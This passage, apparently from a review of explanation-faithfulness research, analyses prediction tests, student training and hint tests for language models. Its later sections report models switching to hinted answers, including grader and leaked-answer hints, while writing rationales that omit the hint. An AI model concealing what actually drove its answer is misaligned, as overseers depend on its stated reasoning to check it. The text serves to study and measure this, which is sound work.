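A second predictor provides more evidence that abstention matters. Hong and Roth repeated the test on Llama's explanations with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering. The last column of the table shows how often the two predictors, after reading the explanation, agreed on whether Llama would reply "NA".

| Explanation of Llama's answer | Gain with GPT-5-mini | Gain with DeepSeek-R1 | Agreement on "NA" |
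|---|---|---|---|
| chain-of-thought rationale | +24.0 | +17.9 | 77% |
| top sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 | 40% |
| top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +3.9 | 44% |
| post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +1.6 | 48% |
| fluent rewrite | +1.7 | +0.6 | 17% |
| top word | −0.3 | −0.1 | 43% |

Rationales still helped the most, by a wide margin. The gain from quoting the top sentence fell by more than three-quarters, and adding the top word no longer reduced that gain. Hong and Roth describe the overall pattern as similar, but only the GPT-5-mini results support the claim that quoting the top sentence helps a lot.

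With every explanation except the rationale, the two predictors agreed less than half the time on whether Llama would abstain. With the fluent rewrites they disagreed on 83% of the questions, largely because DeepSeek-R1 predicted "NA" much more often. Each time they disagreed, exactly one of them was wrong. Guessing whether Llama would abstain was clearly a large part of the task, and rationales made the predictors agree on this much more often. Hong and Roth do not report separate results for the follow-ups that Llama answered and those on which it abstained, which would show how much of the gain came from better predictions of abstention.

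### Which answers the predictor had to predict

Hong and Roth used different instructions to collect plain answers for the attributions, answers followed by post-hoc explanations, and answers preceded by reasoning. They do not state which instructions produced the follow-up answers that GPT-5-mini had to predict. Their printed examples show a single starter answer with all six explanations, which suggests that they used one set of answers for every kind of explanation.

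If those were plain answers, the rationales describe a different way of answering from the one GPT-5-mini had to predict. The large gains would then show that the rationales contain useful facts about the passage, but would be weaker evidence that they reveal how the model decides.

If each kind of explanation instead came with its own follow-up answers, GPT-5-mini was predicting different answers in each comparison. For example, answers given after reasoning could be easier to predict from a rationale because they are more often correct. Collecting all the follow-up answers under both sets of instructions and reporting the gains separately for each set would resolve this.

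### Exchanging rationales between models

Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to the target model by giving GPT-5-mini one model's rationale and asking it to predict another model's answers. Within each row of the table, the target model stays the same and only the source of the rationale changes.

| Target model | With Llama's rationale | With Qwen's rationale | With Mistral's rationale |
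|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | **+24.0** | +22.8 | +19.0 |
| Qwen | +20.1 | **+22.3** | +21.8 |
| Mistral | +16.3 | +17.4 | **+18.4** |

Each model's own rationale (in bold) gave the largest gain, but it beat the average for the other two models' rationales by only 3.1 points for Llama, 1.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Mistral. Overall, another model's rationale produced 91% of the gain from the target model's own. This is close to the share that Mayne and colleagues found, although they used the normalised gain.

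Hong and Roth illustrate the advantage differently, noting that Llama's rationales gain 24.0 points on Llama's answers but an average of 18.2 on the other models' answers, a difference of 5.8. This comparison runs down a column of the table, so the target model changes too. Part of the difference arises because Mistral's answers benefited least from rationales, whichever model wrote them. The same calculation for Mistral's rationales gives 18.4 points on Mistral's answers and 20.4 on the others', as if Mistral's rationales were more informative about other models than about Mistral.

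A simple model shows what each comparison mixes together:

gain = general level + quality of the writer's rationales + ease of improving predictions for this target + bonus for a model's own rationale

Comparing along a row keeps the target fixed, so the third term cancels, but the quality of the rationales still varies. Comparing down a column keeps the writer fixed, but the target varies. Subtracting the average of the six exchanged gains (19.6) from the average of the three own gains (21.5) cancels both effects, because each model appears equally often as writer and as target in each average. This leaves a bonus of about 2.0 points.

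The best evidence that the bonus is real comes from Llama. Its rationales were the least helpful of the three for predicting Qwen and Mistral but the most helpful for predicting Llama, so better writing cannot explain their lead on Llama's own answers. For predicting Qwen, Qwen's own rationales beat Mistral's by only five predictions out of 1,204. If the three sets of rationales were interchangeable, each model's own would still come first for all three targets about one time in 27, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

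Another reason for caution is that Hong and Roth do not mention restricting the exchange to models with the same starter answer, a restriction Mayne and colleagues did apply. If Llama answered "Arthur Woolf" and Qwen answered "NA", Qwen's rationale could reduce the gain even if Llama's rationale contained nothing specific to Llama. The true bonus may therefore be smaller than two points, and Mayne and colleagues' matched comparison is stronger evidence that explanations contain some information about the models that wrote them.

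The missing passage could also explain why so much of the gain transfers between models. Three models that read the same passage will often cite the same facts, so a rationale from any of them can give the predictor those facts. Hong and Roth doubt that leaked answers explain the whole gain, because rationales also helped in a separate experiment where they trained small models to imitate the targets.

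### Why the StrategyQA results might differ

The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain the near-tie on StrategyQA and the clear lead of rationales on SQuAD 2.0.

| | StrategyQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | general knowledge | a passage apparently missing from the predictor's prompt |
| Target model's answer | yes or no | words from the passage, or "NA" |
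| Follow-up question | a variation on the starter question | another question about the same passage |
| Predictor declines to give an answer | always counts as wrong | counts as right if the target model abstains |
| Instructions for the explanations | a trace of reasoning, or a justification | evidence step by step, or a concise justification |
| Target models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 | three models with 7–8 billion parameters |

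No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these differences is responsible, so the following explanations are conjectures.

The missing passage seems the most likely cause. On StrategyQA, the predictors probably already knew many of the facts in an explanation, and much of the benefit came from their abstaining less often, which happened with both kinds of explanation. On SQuAD 2.0, the predictor needed facts and wording that it could get only from the explanation, and the instructions led rationales to include more of them. Hong and Roth could test this by repeating the experiment with the passage in the prompt both times. If the rationales' lead shrank to a few points, most of the original lead came from passing on the passage's text.

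The choice of follow-up questions could have a similar effect. When a follow-up is a variation on the starter question, the reason for the first answer often bears on the second, whether the model wrote that reason before or after answering. A random question about the same passage may be about something else, such as how the cylinder of a steam engine loses heat. A short justification of the answer "Arthur Woolf" then helps little, but a rationale that cites more of the passage might contain the relevant fact. Follow-ups that change one detail of the starter question, such as the year of the patent, would make the SQuAD test more like the one on StrategyQA.

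Unanswerable questions may also explain the lead. A rationale that explains why the passage does not support an answer helps the predictor with other questions that share the same false premise, and StrategyQA has no equivalent. If this is the main cause, the lead should mostly disappear on pairs where the passage answers both questions.

Whether a model writes its explanation before or after its answer may still matter, at least for small models. Models as capable as GPT-4 may give the same answer to a simple question whether or not they reason first, so their rationales and justifications would contain much the same reasons. A model with 7 billion parameters might depend more on what it has just written. To test this, an experimenter would have to use the same instructions about evidence and length for both kinds of explanation, change only the order, and ask small and large models the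 same questions.

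## Learning a model's behaviour from explained examples

Most of the predictors discussed so far could see an explanation while they predicted. Such an explanation can help by supplying a single fact relevant to the follow-up question, as many of the rationales about SQuAD passages probably did. In another design, the predictor first studies several inputs with the target model's answers and explanations, then predicts the model's answers to new inputs without seeing explanations for them. Hase and Bansal's forward test used this design with students, and researchers have since repeated it with language models in place of the students.

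### What a predictor can take from explained examples

In an invented example, a model that sorts biographies by profession labels almost anyone described as "board-certified" a surgeon. The predictor studies 20 biographies with the model's labels. One describes a physician whom the model labelled a surgeon, and an attribution marks "board-certified" as the most important word. The test then includes a biography that plainly describes a board-certified dentist. A predictor that has understood the pattern will expect the model to label the dentist a surgeon.

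The baseline for the prediction gain is the predictor's accuracy after studying the same examples without explanations. This baseline is hard to beat because the labels alone reveal a good deal about the model. For example, a careful predictor might notice from the labels how the model treats board-certified people, without seeing any attribution.

The explanations concern other texts, so they cannot reveal the test answer or a fact in the test input that the predictor overlooked. A gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the predictor learned something general. The lack of a gain is harder to interpret, because it could have several causes. The explanations might be unfaithful, or they might give faithful reasons that apply to only one input, such as the dates in the passage about Arthur Woolf. The predictor might also have failed to compare the examples, or had trouble remembering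 them, as some of Hase and Bansal's students did.

Learning a model's behaviour is also different from checking one of its answers. A user study in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* examined how evidence and explanations help people validate a model's fact-checking verdicts. Someone could validate those verdicts well and still be unable to predict the model's verdict on the next claim.

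### An early negative result

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, a benchmark that runs the whole test without human participants. They treat simulatability as a necessary condition for explanations that are both faithful and complete. On this view, an explanation that does not help the predictor is either unfaithful or incomplete, provided that the predictor can use what it reads.

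They tried four kinds of explanation on two small open models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl and vicuna-7b-v1.3:

- counterfactuals, which show a similar input that the model answers differently
- rationalisations, which are written justifications of the model's answer
- attention scores, which show how strongly the network weighted each word when it passed information between words
- integrated gradients, the attribution method that Arora and colleagues had tested on hotel reviews

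Averaged over all the topics in the benchmark, none of the four did better than a control without explanations. Gains on some topics may have been cancelled out by losses on others, and models this small may write poor justifications. Mills and colleagues also regard their benchmark as an imperfect substitute for human evaluation, which they consider the gold standard. But the result for attributions resembles that of Hase and Bansal, who found no clear gain from any method in their forward test with students.

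### Six classifiers and four predictors

In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a larger test of the same design. It extends ConSim, a 2025 test in which several of the same researchers compared concept explanations. Concept explanations describe a model by the broader ideas that its internal numbers seem to represent. To produce them, Poché and colleagues searched for recurring patterns in a model's internal numbers, labelled each pattern with the words that activated it most strongly, and calculated how much it contributed to each possible answer. For the answer "dentist", one pattern was labelled "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified, registry".

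The target models were six text classifiers, one for each dataset. Two classified film reviews as positive or negative, two labelled text by emotion, one sorted news by topic and one sorted biographies by profession. The biography dataset and one of the emotion datasets have 28 classes each, and the researchers took groups of three classes from them that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon.

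In each run, the predictor could study up to 20 texts before predicting the labels of 20 others. The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier had labelled half of them wrongly. Each predictor made about 10,000 predictions per type of prompt, over 50 runs for each of ten groups of classes.

Besides concepts, the study covered attributions and rationales. For attributions, the researchers compared ten methods and kept LIME, although its average lead over the others was at most 0.4 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. Separate small language models wrote the rationales, because a classifier outputs only a label. The rationales are therefore another model's account of the classifier's decision, so we can infer little from their results about chain-of-thought rationales or post-hoc explanations in which a target model explains itself.

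The table shows which explanations made a statistically significant difference compared with the same prompt without them. Three prompts included concepts. One of these listed the main concepts for each class and contained no examples.

| Predictor | Concepts (three prompts) | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | three gains | gain | no clear difference |
| Gemma 4 12B | two gains | no clear difference | no clear difference |
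| Phi-4 | three gains | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Llama 3.1 8B | two losses | loss | loss |

The Qwen, Gemma and Phi predictors averaged between 64% and 68% accuracy whatever the prompt contained. Including concepts in the prompt generally added one to three percentage points. With so many predictions, that gain is statistically significant, but it would make little difference to anyone trying to predict a classifier's output.

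Llama did best with examples that had no explanations. Poché and colleagues suggest that its results could be dismissed because it was the weakest of the four predictors. But dropping the one predictor that disagrees, after seeing its results, would make the findings look more consistent than they are. A weak predictor may lose track of what matters in a longer prompt, which is a reason to report each predictor separately. Weak predictors also don't always do worse with explanations, since those used by Mayne and colleagues gained more from them than the stronger predictors did.

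### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

One of the baseline prompts contained only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so it gave the predictor no information about the classifier. The predictor still matched the classifier's labels more than 70% of the time on several datasets, which it can only have done by classifying the texts itself.

Because the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, the score splits into two equal parts:

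score = ½ × agreement where the classifier was right + ½ × agreement where it was wrong

A predictor that always named the correct class would score ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. To reach 0.7, a predictor must match at least 40% of the classifier's wrong answers, even if it matches all the correct ones. So the predictors made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers without having seen them. A likely reason is that some texts are ambiguous or have doubtful labels in the dataset. If a comment sounds angry but the dataset labels it "annoyance", both the classifier and the predictor may choose "anger".

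On the IMDB film reviews, the same habit produced low scores. Without examples, all four predictors identified the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time. But they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, whatever the prompt contained, because they did not anticipate its mistakes. A predictor that is better at the task will not necessarily score higher on this test, because one that answers every question correctly scores only 50%.

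The instructions may have encouraged this. The standard prompt told the predictor to assign a class to each text, and presented the classifier's outputs simply as labels. The only sign that it should reproduce the classifier's mistakes was that half of the labels in the examples were wrong. In a separate test with concept explanations, Poché and colleagues told the predictor to reproduce the classifier's outputs even where it disagreed with them, and scores generally fell. The predictor may have started to predict mistakes but been unable to identify where they would occur.

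Several other results suggest that the predictors relied mainly on their own understanding of the task:

- On average, any two types of prompt led to the same prediction between 77% and 90% of the time. At least a tenth of the predictions therefore changed, but accuracy hardly did, so the changes must have hurt almost as often as they helped. If 10 predictions in 100 change and accuracy rises by two points, for instance, six may have become right and four wrong.
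- One method produced the sensible concept about teeth for the class "dentist". Another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a sign that someone was not a dentist. On the group of medical professions, the predictor's average accuracy was 71.2% with either method.
- Explanations helped most clearly on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors did worse on their own.

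Another, simpler explanation for the dentist example is that the predictor may have learned nothing from the concept. Anyone who knows what a dentist is already associates dentists with teeth, so a sensible concept can be accurate without containing any information specific to the model.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. To test this, an experimenter could train a classifier to follow a strange rule, such as the one about board-certified people, and give the predictor an explanation that states the rule. If the predictor still labelled board-certified dentists as dentists, it would be failing to use relevant information. If it predicted "surgeon" instead, the study's small gains would more likely be due to uninformative explanations.

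### Hiding the names of the classes

To address task-solving, ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1. A predictor then can't answer "dentist" from its own knowledge and has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations.

An explanation can help with this without revealing anything about how the classifier decides. To show this, Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation, in which the concept for each class was just the name of that class. When the class names were visible, the predictor's accuracy was within 0.2 points of its accuracy without explanations. When the names were hidden, the explanation associated Class_0 with "surgeon" and so gave the predictor a key to the labels. It now beat every other concept method, with a lead of 13.8 points over no explanation and 2.2 points over the sparse autoencoder, which was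 the best of the real methods. (A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that represents each text with a few active patterns.)

The sparse autoencoder's lead over no explanation was therefore about 11.6 points when the names were hidden, compared with about two points at most when they were visible. The explanations had the same content in both cases, so most of the larger gain probably came from revealing what the labels meant. This also casts doubt on ConSim's original ranking of concept methods. Poché and colleagues reproduced its broad order, but that ranking pools prompts with visible and hidden names, and most of the separation between methods appeared when the names were hidden.

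A key to the labels is especially useful when the texts are chosen so that the classifier is wrong about half of them. For example, a classifier might label half of a set of 10 positive and 10 negative film reviews correctly. If it is right about 6 of the positive reviews, it must be right about 4 of the negative ones, so it labels 6 reviews of each kind as positive. A predictor that sees only Class_0 and Class_1 therefore cannot tell from the reviews' sentiment which label means what, but an explanation that mentions praise or criticism may immediately show which is which.

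Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because a synonym or a phrase such as "dental practice" would still reveal the label. Giving every predictor the key would make the comparison fair, but it would also restore the class names and let the predictor solve the task itself again. Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation as a baseline whenever the names are hidden, so that a real method gets credit only for improving on that baseline.

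The experiments with hidden names tested only concept explanations. Rationales would probably reveal at least as much about the label, since a written reason for the label "dentist" is likely to mention dentistry.

All four predictors in the study had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. The researchers warn that larger models might behave differently, and that the predictors had probably seen these classification tasks in training. A larger model that reasons might compare the 20 examples more carefully and detect an odd pattern. It might also be better at the task and so rely on its own answers even more. The researchers recommend using several predictors and tasks that are new or hard to solve from general knowledge.

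### Training a student on the explanations

An experimenter can train a predictor on examples instead of giving it the examples to read. The predictor is then a student that learns to imitate the answers of the target model, its teacher. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2022), Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues examined how much a teacher's explanations help such a student. Hong and Roth followed this approach in June 2026 to check their own comparison of attributions, chain-of-thought rationales and post-hoc explanations on SQuAD 2.0.

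Hong and Roth used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, as the student. They trained one version to reproduce only the teacher's answers, and another to reproduce both the answers and the explanations. Both versions had to write an answer and an explanation, so their outputs had the same format. In the test, each version received a passage and a follow-up question but no explanation from the teacher, and Hong and Roth compared its answer with the teacher's.

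Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, a number that is smaller when the student assigns a higher probability to the correct next token. If *x* is the passage with its question and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the training text, the losses are:

- answer loss: *L*(answer) = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the answer
- explanation loss: *L*(explanation) = the same sum over the tokens of the explanation
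- total loss: *L* = *L*(answer) + λ × *L*(explanation)

λ (lambda) sets how much weight the explanation gets in the student's training. When λ is zero, the student learns only from answers. The gain is the accuracy of the student trained with explanations minus the accuracy of the student trained only on answers.

The choice of λ matters because explanations are much longer than answers. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 to the two tokens of "Arthur Woolf". The answer loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.9, or about 0.33. If the explanation has 20 tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.5, the explanation loss is 20 × 0.69, or about 13.9. With λ = 1, the explanation would add about 40 times as much to the total loss as the answer, and training might improve the student's explanations at the expense of its answers. Hong and Roth do not report the value they used.

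The table shows the gain in exactly matching answers, in percentage points, for students of two of the target models.

| Explanation used in training | Student of Llama | Student of Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| chain-of-thought rationale | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| post-hoc explanation | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| fluent rewrite | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| top sentence | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| top sentence and top word | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| top word | −0.8 | 0.0 |

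Training on the top-attributed sentences left the students no better than training on answers alone, although quoting the same sentences had helped GPT-5-mini a good deal. Results were similar for students of the third target model, Qwen2.5-7B, with changes of at most 0.2 points for the three templates.

Unlike the students, GPT-5-mini apparently could not read the passage. A student that has the whole passage gains little from learning to quote a sentence from it. The disappearance of the gains therefore supports the suspicion that attributions had helped GPT-5-mini mainly by giving it parts of the passage. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a small student may also be unable to learn from quoted sentences that a larger predictor can use.

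The same reasoning applies to rationales. With GPT-5-mini as the predictor, Mistral's rationales had been far ahead of its post-hoc explanations, but that lead disappeared when the student could read the passage. Llama's rationales still led by almost 15 points, so access to the passage cannot be the whole explanation.

### How consistent the student results are

Hong and Roth write that chain-of-thought was the only kind of explanation that consistently produced gains in training. Yet post-hoc explanations also helped both students in the table, and for Mistral the gain was larger than that from chain-of-thought rationales. The results are similar on word overlap, a more lenient measure, where post-hoc explanations produced gains of 0.5 points for Llama and 4.1 for Mistral. The claim can therefore be right only if post-hoc explanations failed to help the student of Qwen, and a single failure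 would be weak evidence of a general difference between the two kinds of explanation.

The dataset has 1,204 question pairs, and most of the gains correspond to whole numbers of pairs. Rationales gave Llama's student a net gain of 184 matching answers, while post-hoc explanations gave it 6. Mistral's student gained about 40 from rationales and about 52 from post-hoc explanations. The gain of 6 could easily be due to chance. So could the difference of about 12 between Mistral's two gains, which is too small to show that post-hoc explanations are better for training.

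Training also introduces random variation. Two students trained on identical data can give slightly different answers if, for example, they see the data in a different order. Hong and Roth report no repeated training runs, so the size of this variation is unknown. It would have to be very large to explain Llama's 15.3-point gain, but it might explain gains of 3 or 4 points.

Training Qwen's student on the top sentence and word changed neither exact matches nor word overlap by even a thousandth of a point. This is surprising, because two separately trained students would rarely score so similarly. The explanation loss may have had almost no influence on training, or the results may contain an error.

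The order of the student's output could also affect the large gain for Llama. In Hong and Roth's formulas, the answer comes before the explanation, so the student cannot use its explanation to reach its answer, and any benefit must come from what it learned during training. If the training texts instead kept the rationale in its original place before the answer, the answer-trained student would have been at a disadvantage. It would have learned to answer with Llama's rationale already written out, but in the test it would have had to rely on its own rationale, which it had not been trained to write. Part of the 15.3-point gain could then be due to this disadvantage in the baseline.

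To check whether the student experiment agreed with the earlier one, Hong and Roth calculated a rank correlation for each kind of explanation. It shows whether the target models with the largest gains in one experiment also had the largest gains in the other. They found the strongest agreement for rationales and take it as a sign that rationales are consistent across the two methods. But there were only three target models, each counted once for exact matches and once for word overlap, and these two measures usually move together. With three models and no ties, the correlation is:

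ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 4

With three models, the rank correlation between the two experiments can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1). Two unrelated experiments would put three models in the same order one time in six, so even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence of consistency. It also would not reflect the size of the gains. Llama's rationales produced a larger gain than Mistral's in both experiments, but the difference was 5.6 points with GPT-5-mini and 12.0 points with the students.

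Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the large gain for Llama, since its student saw no explanations during the test, but it is unclear what the student learned. Rationales that cite evidence step by step may have taught it to read passages more carefully, and especially to recognise questions that a passage does not answer. Getting better at the task in this way would make it agree more often with any competent teacher.

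Swapping rationales between models would help separate the two. An experimenter could train a student on Llama's answers paired with Mistral's rationales, leaving out questions on which the two models disagree. If this student imitated Llama as well as one trained on Llama's own rationales, the gain would reflect better reading. Hong and Roth report this kind of swap only for GPT-5-mini, not for the students.

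## Tests that change the input or the reasoning to check faithfulness

A prediction gain shows that an explanation contains useful information, but the target model may not have used that information to reach its answer. To test what the model did use, an experimenter changes part of the input or the reasoning, observes whether the answer changes, and compares the result with the explanation.

### Adding a hint

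One question in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, asks which culture of temple-mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from Alibaba, correctly answers "Mississippian". If the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, use this example to explain the hint test:

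1. The target model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. The experimenter keeps only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. A second language model, the judge, reads the rationale and decides whether it acknowledges the hint's influence.

One rationale passes because the model writes that Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. Another fails because the model just claims that the Hohokam were associated with the temple mounds, without mentioning the professor. In some failures, the hint may not have caused the change, because models also change 1% to 5% of their answers without any hint. The hints changed about 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers.

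Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Chua and Evans, models of that time, such as GPT-3.5, wrote reasoning that did not mention the hints. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, do better. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks this training. The rate depended heavily on the hint. When a black square marked the right answers in a set of examples and then a wrong answer in the question, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the square's influence only 25% of the time. When a user just asked "Are you sure?", all the models acknowledged the influence very rarely, if at all.

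### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained almost none of this variation.

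DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's tests, compared with 39% in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues. Young suggests that the model may have changed between the studies, the new hints were more explicit, and the judges applied different criteria.

The choice of judge alone makes a large difference. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4 with a two-stage method on the same rationales. Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the answer depended on the hint. The two-stage method passes any rationale that contains certain phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and sends the rest to three other models for a vote.

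| Hint | Two-stage method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| hidden data about the question contains this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 88.4% | 79.4% |

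For the professor hint, 883 rationales passed the two-stage method but failed Claude Sonnet 4's check, and only 2 did the reverse. Many of the 883 presumably mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A reader of such a rationale still doesn't know what the model would answer without the hint.

The hint test also works for post-hoc explanations if the judge reads the justification instead of the rationale. Young comes closest to this by searching for hint-related words in both the private reasoning and the text that users see. These words appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in the visible text in only 28.6%. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but the prompt only asked them to select one answer, so some of the visible texts may have contained little more than the letter of the chosen answer.

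### Deleting the parts that an attribution marks

The usual check for feature attributions is to delete the highest-scoring parts of the input. If the answer stays the same, it apparently did not depend on those parts. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this test to compare attribution methods.

Madsen and colleagues tested lists of important words that the target model wrote itself, which for a film review might include "great" and "amazing". They replaced each listed word with "REDACTED" and asked the model for the sentiment again in a new session, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The list passed if the model could no longer classify the review. Llama 2 70B's lists did well on two of the four datasets but not on film reviews, and results varied between models.

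Deleting words can produce text unlike what the model normally reads. Removing "never" from "I have never seen anything so moving" leaves "I have seen anything so moving". If the answer changes, the cause may be the broken sentence rather than the lost information. Madsen and colleagues used the marker to reduce this problem and told the model to expect it. The instruction barely affected Llama 2 70B's accuracy, but that does not show how the model reacts to a text full of markers.

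A list of every word in the review would pass this test without explaining anything, so researchers should also delete the same number of random words and compare the results. A list containing only "great" might fail because "amazing" remains, even if the model relied on both words, so they should also delete words in combination.

An explanation can pass a deletion test without helping people predict the model's answers. In the hotel review experiment, the logistic regression's word weights should pass easily, since deleting a word changes the model's score by essentially that word's weight, but they did not clearly help people predict its answers. The wording of an explanation also affects how much it helps. Hong and Roth's quoted sentences and fluent rewrites came from the same attributions, but their prediction gains differed greatly, and a deletion test of the underlying scores would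 not have detected that difference.

### Cutting and editing the reasoning

An experimenter can also test a rationale by changing the reasoning itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut rationales short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes into them. In the Woolf example, an experimenter might keep only the first few words of the rationale, or change the year of the patent, and then have the model answer. If the model still names Arthur Woolf, the missing or altered text was not necessary for the answer. Lanham and colleagues argue that there is then no strong reason to believe the rationale is faithful.

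On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, answers depended more on the rationale as models grew to 13 billion parameters, and less in even larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this result came from a single family of models. Its title also suggests a simpler interpretation, that a large model may be able to answer an easy question before it writes anything, so cutting the rationale makes no difference. The rationale could still correctly describe how the model reaches the answer.

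The test cannot apply to post-hoc explanations, because they are written after the answer and cannot affect it. Yet they improved predictions on StrategyQA about as much as rationales did, so an explanation can be useful for prediction even if it did not influence the answer.

### Can a rationale omit a hint and still be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale can fail the hint test and still be faithful, because it may be incomplete without being false. They ran the hint test on three small models and gave the rationales that failed two more tests. In the first, they replaced the whole rationale with three dots. In the second, they took one step of the rationale at a time, trained the model to forget it, and asked the question again without a rationale. A rationale passed this second test if forgetting any single step changed the answer.

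The table shows the results for the professor hint on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The last two columns include only the failed rationales suitable for each test, which excludes, for example, the many that Llama 3 8B left empty.

| Target model | Failed the hint test | Dots changed the answer | Forgetting a step changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,181 of 1,427 (83%) | 531 of 1,181 (45%) | 239 of 711 (34%) |
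| Llama 3.2 3B | 158 of 161 (98%) | 61 of 158 (39%) | 54 of 83 (65%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 318 of 345 (92%) | 44 of 78 (56%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |

These results vary a great deal between datasets. On StrategyQA, not one of Gemma's 83 failed rationales passed either test.

The forgetting test is also lenient, because each extra step gives a rationale another chance to pass. The rule for choosing the training settings allowed up to 5% of answers to unrelated questions to change. If each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a ten-step rationale would pass by accident about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

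In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect from its effect through the rationale. Here is how the calculation would work for the mound builders, with invented probabilities.

| Hint in the prompt | Rationale | Probability of "Hohokam" |
|---|---|---|
| no | written without the hint | 0.10 |
| yes | written without the hint | 0.30 |
| no | written with the hint | 0.50 |

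The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the effect through the rationale is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. With the professor hint, the effect through the rationale was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the rationales did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such rationales do more than justify an answer the model has already chosen.

The best objection is that a rationale can influence an answer without revealing why the model wrote that rationale. Suppose a rationale falsely claims that the Hohokam built the temple mounds. Inserting this claim into a prompt without the professor's hint would make the answer "Hohokam" more likely, so the rationale would have an effect. But the model made the claim only because of the hint, which the rationale doesn't mention. Someone who trusted the rationale would wrongly expect the model to answer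 "Hohokam" even without the hint.

Their evidence that models often mention a hint if they get enough attempts also relies on an inaccurate judge, gpt-oss-20b. Measured against their own reading of 100 rationales, its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, which implies that it found 5 of 16 real acknowledgements and wrongly reported 9 among the other 84 rationales. If it makes such mistakes at random, it would report at least one acknowledgement in 16 attempts that never mention the hint about 84% of the time (1 − (75/84)¹⁶).

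Gemma's rate of nearly 90% for the professor hint may therefore consist mostly of false reports by the judge. The judge cannot have been this unreliable for every hint, since the rates for the metadata and black-square hints stayed low. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on rationales that contained no words from the hint and got similar results, so those two tests are less vulnerable to the judge's mistakes.

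They also considered whether taking many attempts just selects the rare honest ones. They reply that the rate rises steadily with the number of attempts, but more attempts can never make at least one acknowledgement less likely.

### Training rationales to support prediction

Hase and Potts turn the hint test into a prediction test. The starter question contains the hint, and the follow-up is the same question without it. A predictor reads the rationale and predicts whether the target model's answer will change. Unlike the ordinary hint test, this one also penalises a rationale that attributes an answer to the hint when the model would have given that answer anyway.

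They then train the target model to write rationales that help the predictor. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The target model answers the starter question and the follow-up.
2. The predictor reads the starter question, the rationale and the answer, and predicts the follow-up answer.
3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the rationale to state the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the predictor succeed.
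4. Training makes the successful rationales more likely and the failed ones less likely. Cases in which the rationale changed whether the predictor was right count five times as much.

The main target model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the predictors were Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3. On MMLU questions with hints, training raised the predictor's score by about 35 points. Hase and Potts's abstract describes such gains as accuracy points, but the score is the G-mean, which combines two rates:

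G-mean = √(share of hint-driven answers recognised × share of unaffected answers recognised)

The two scales can differ considerably. Suppose a hint changes the target model's answer on 200 of 1,000 questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-driven answers recognised | 50 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
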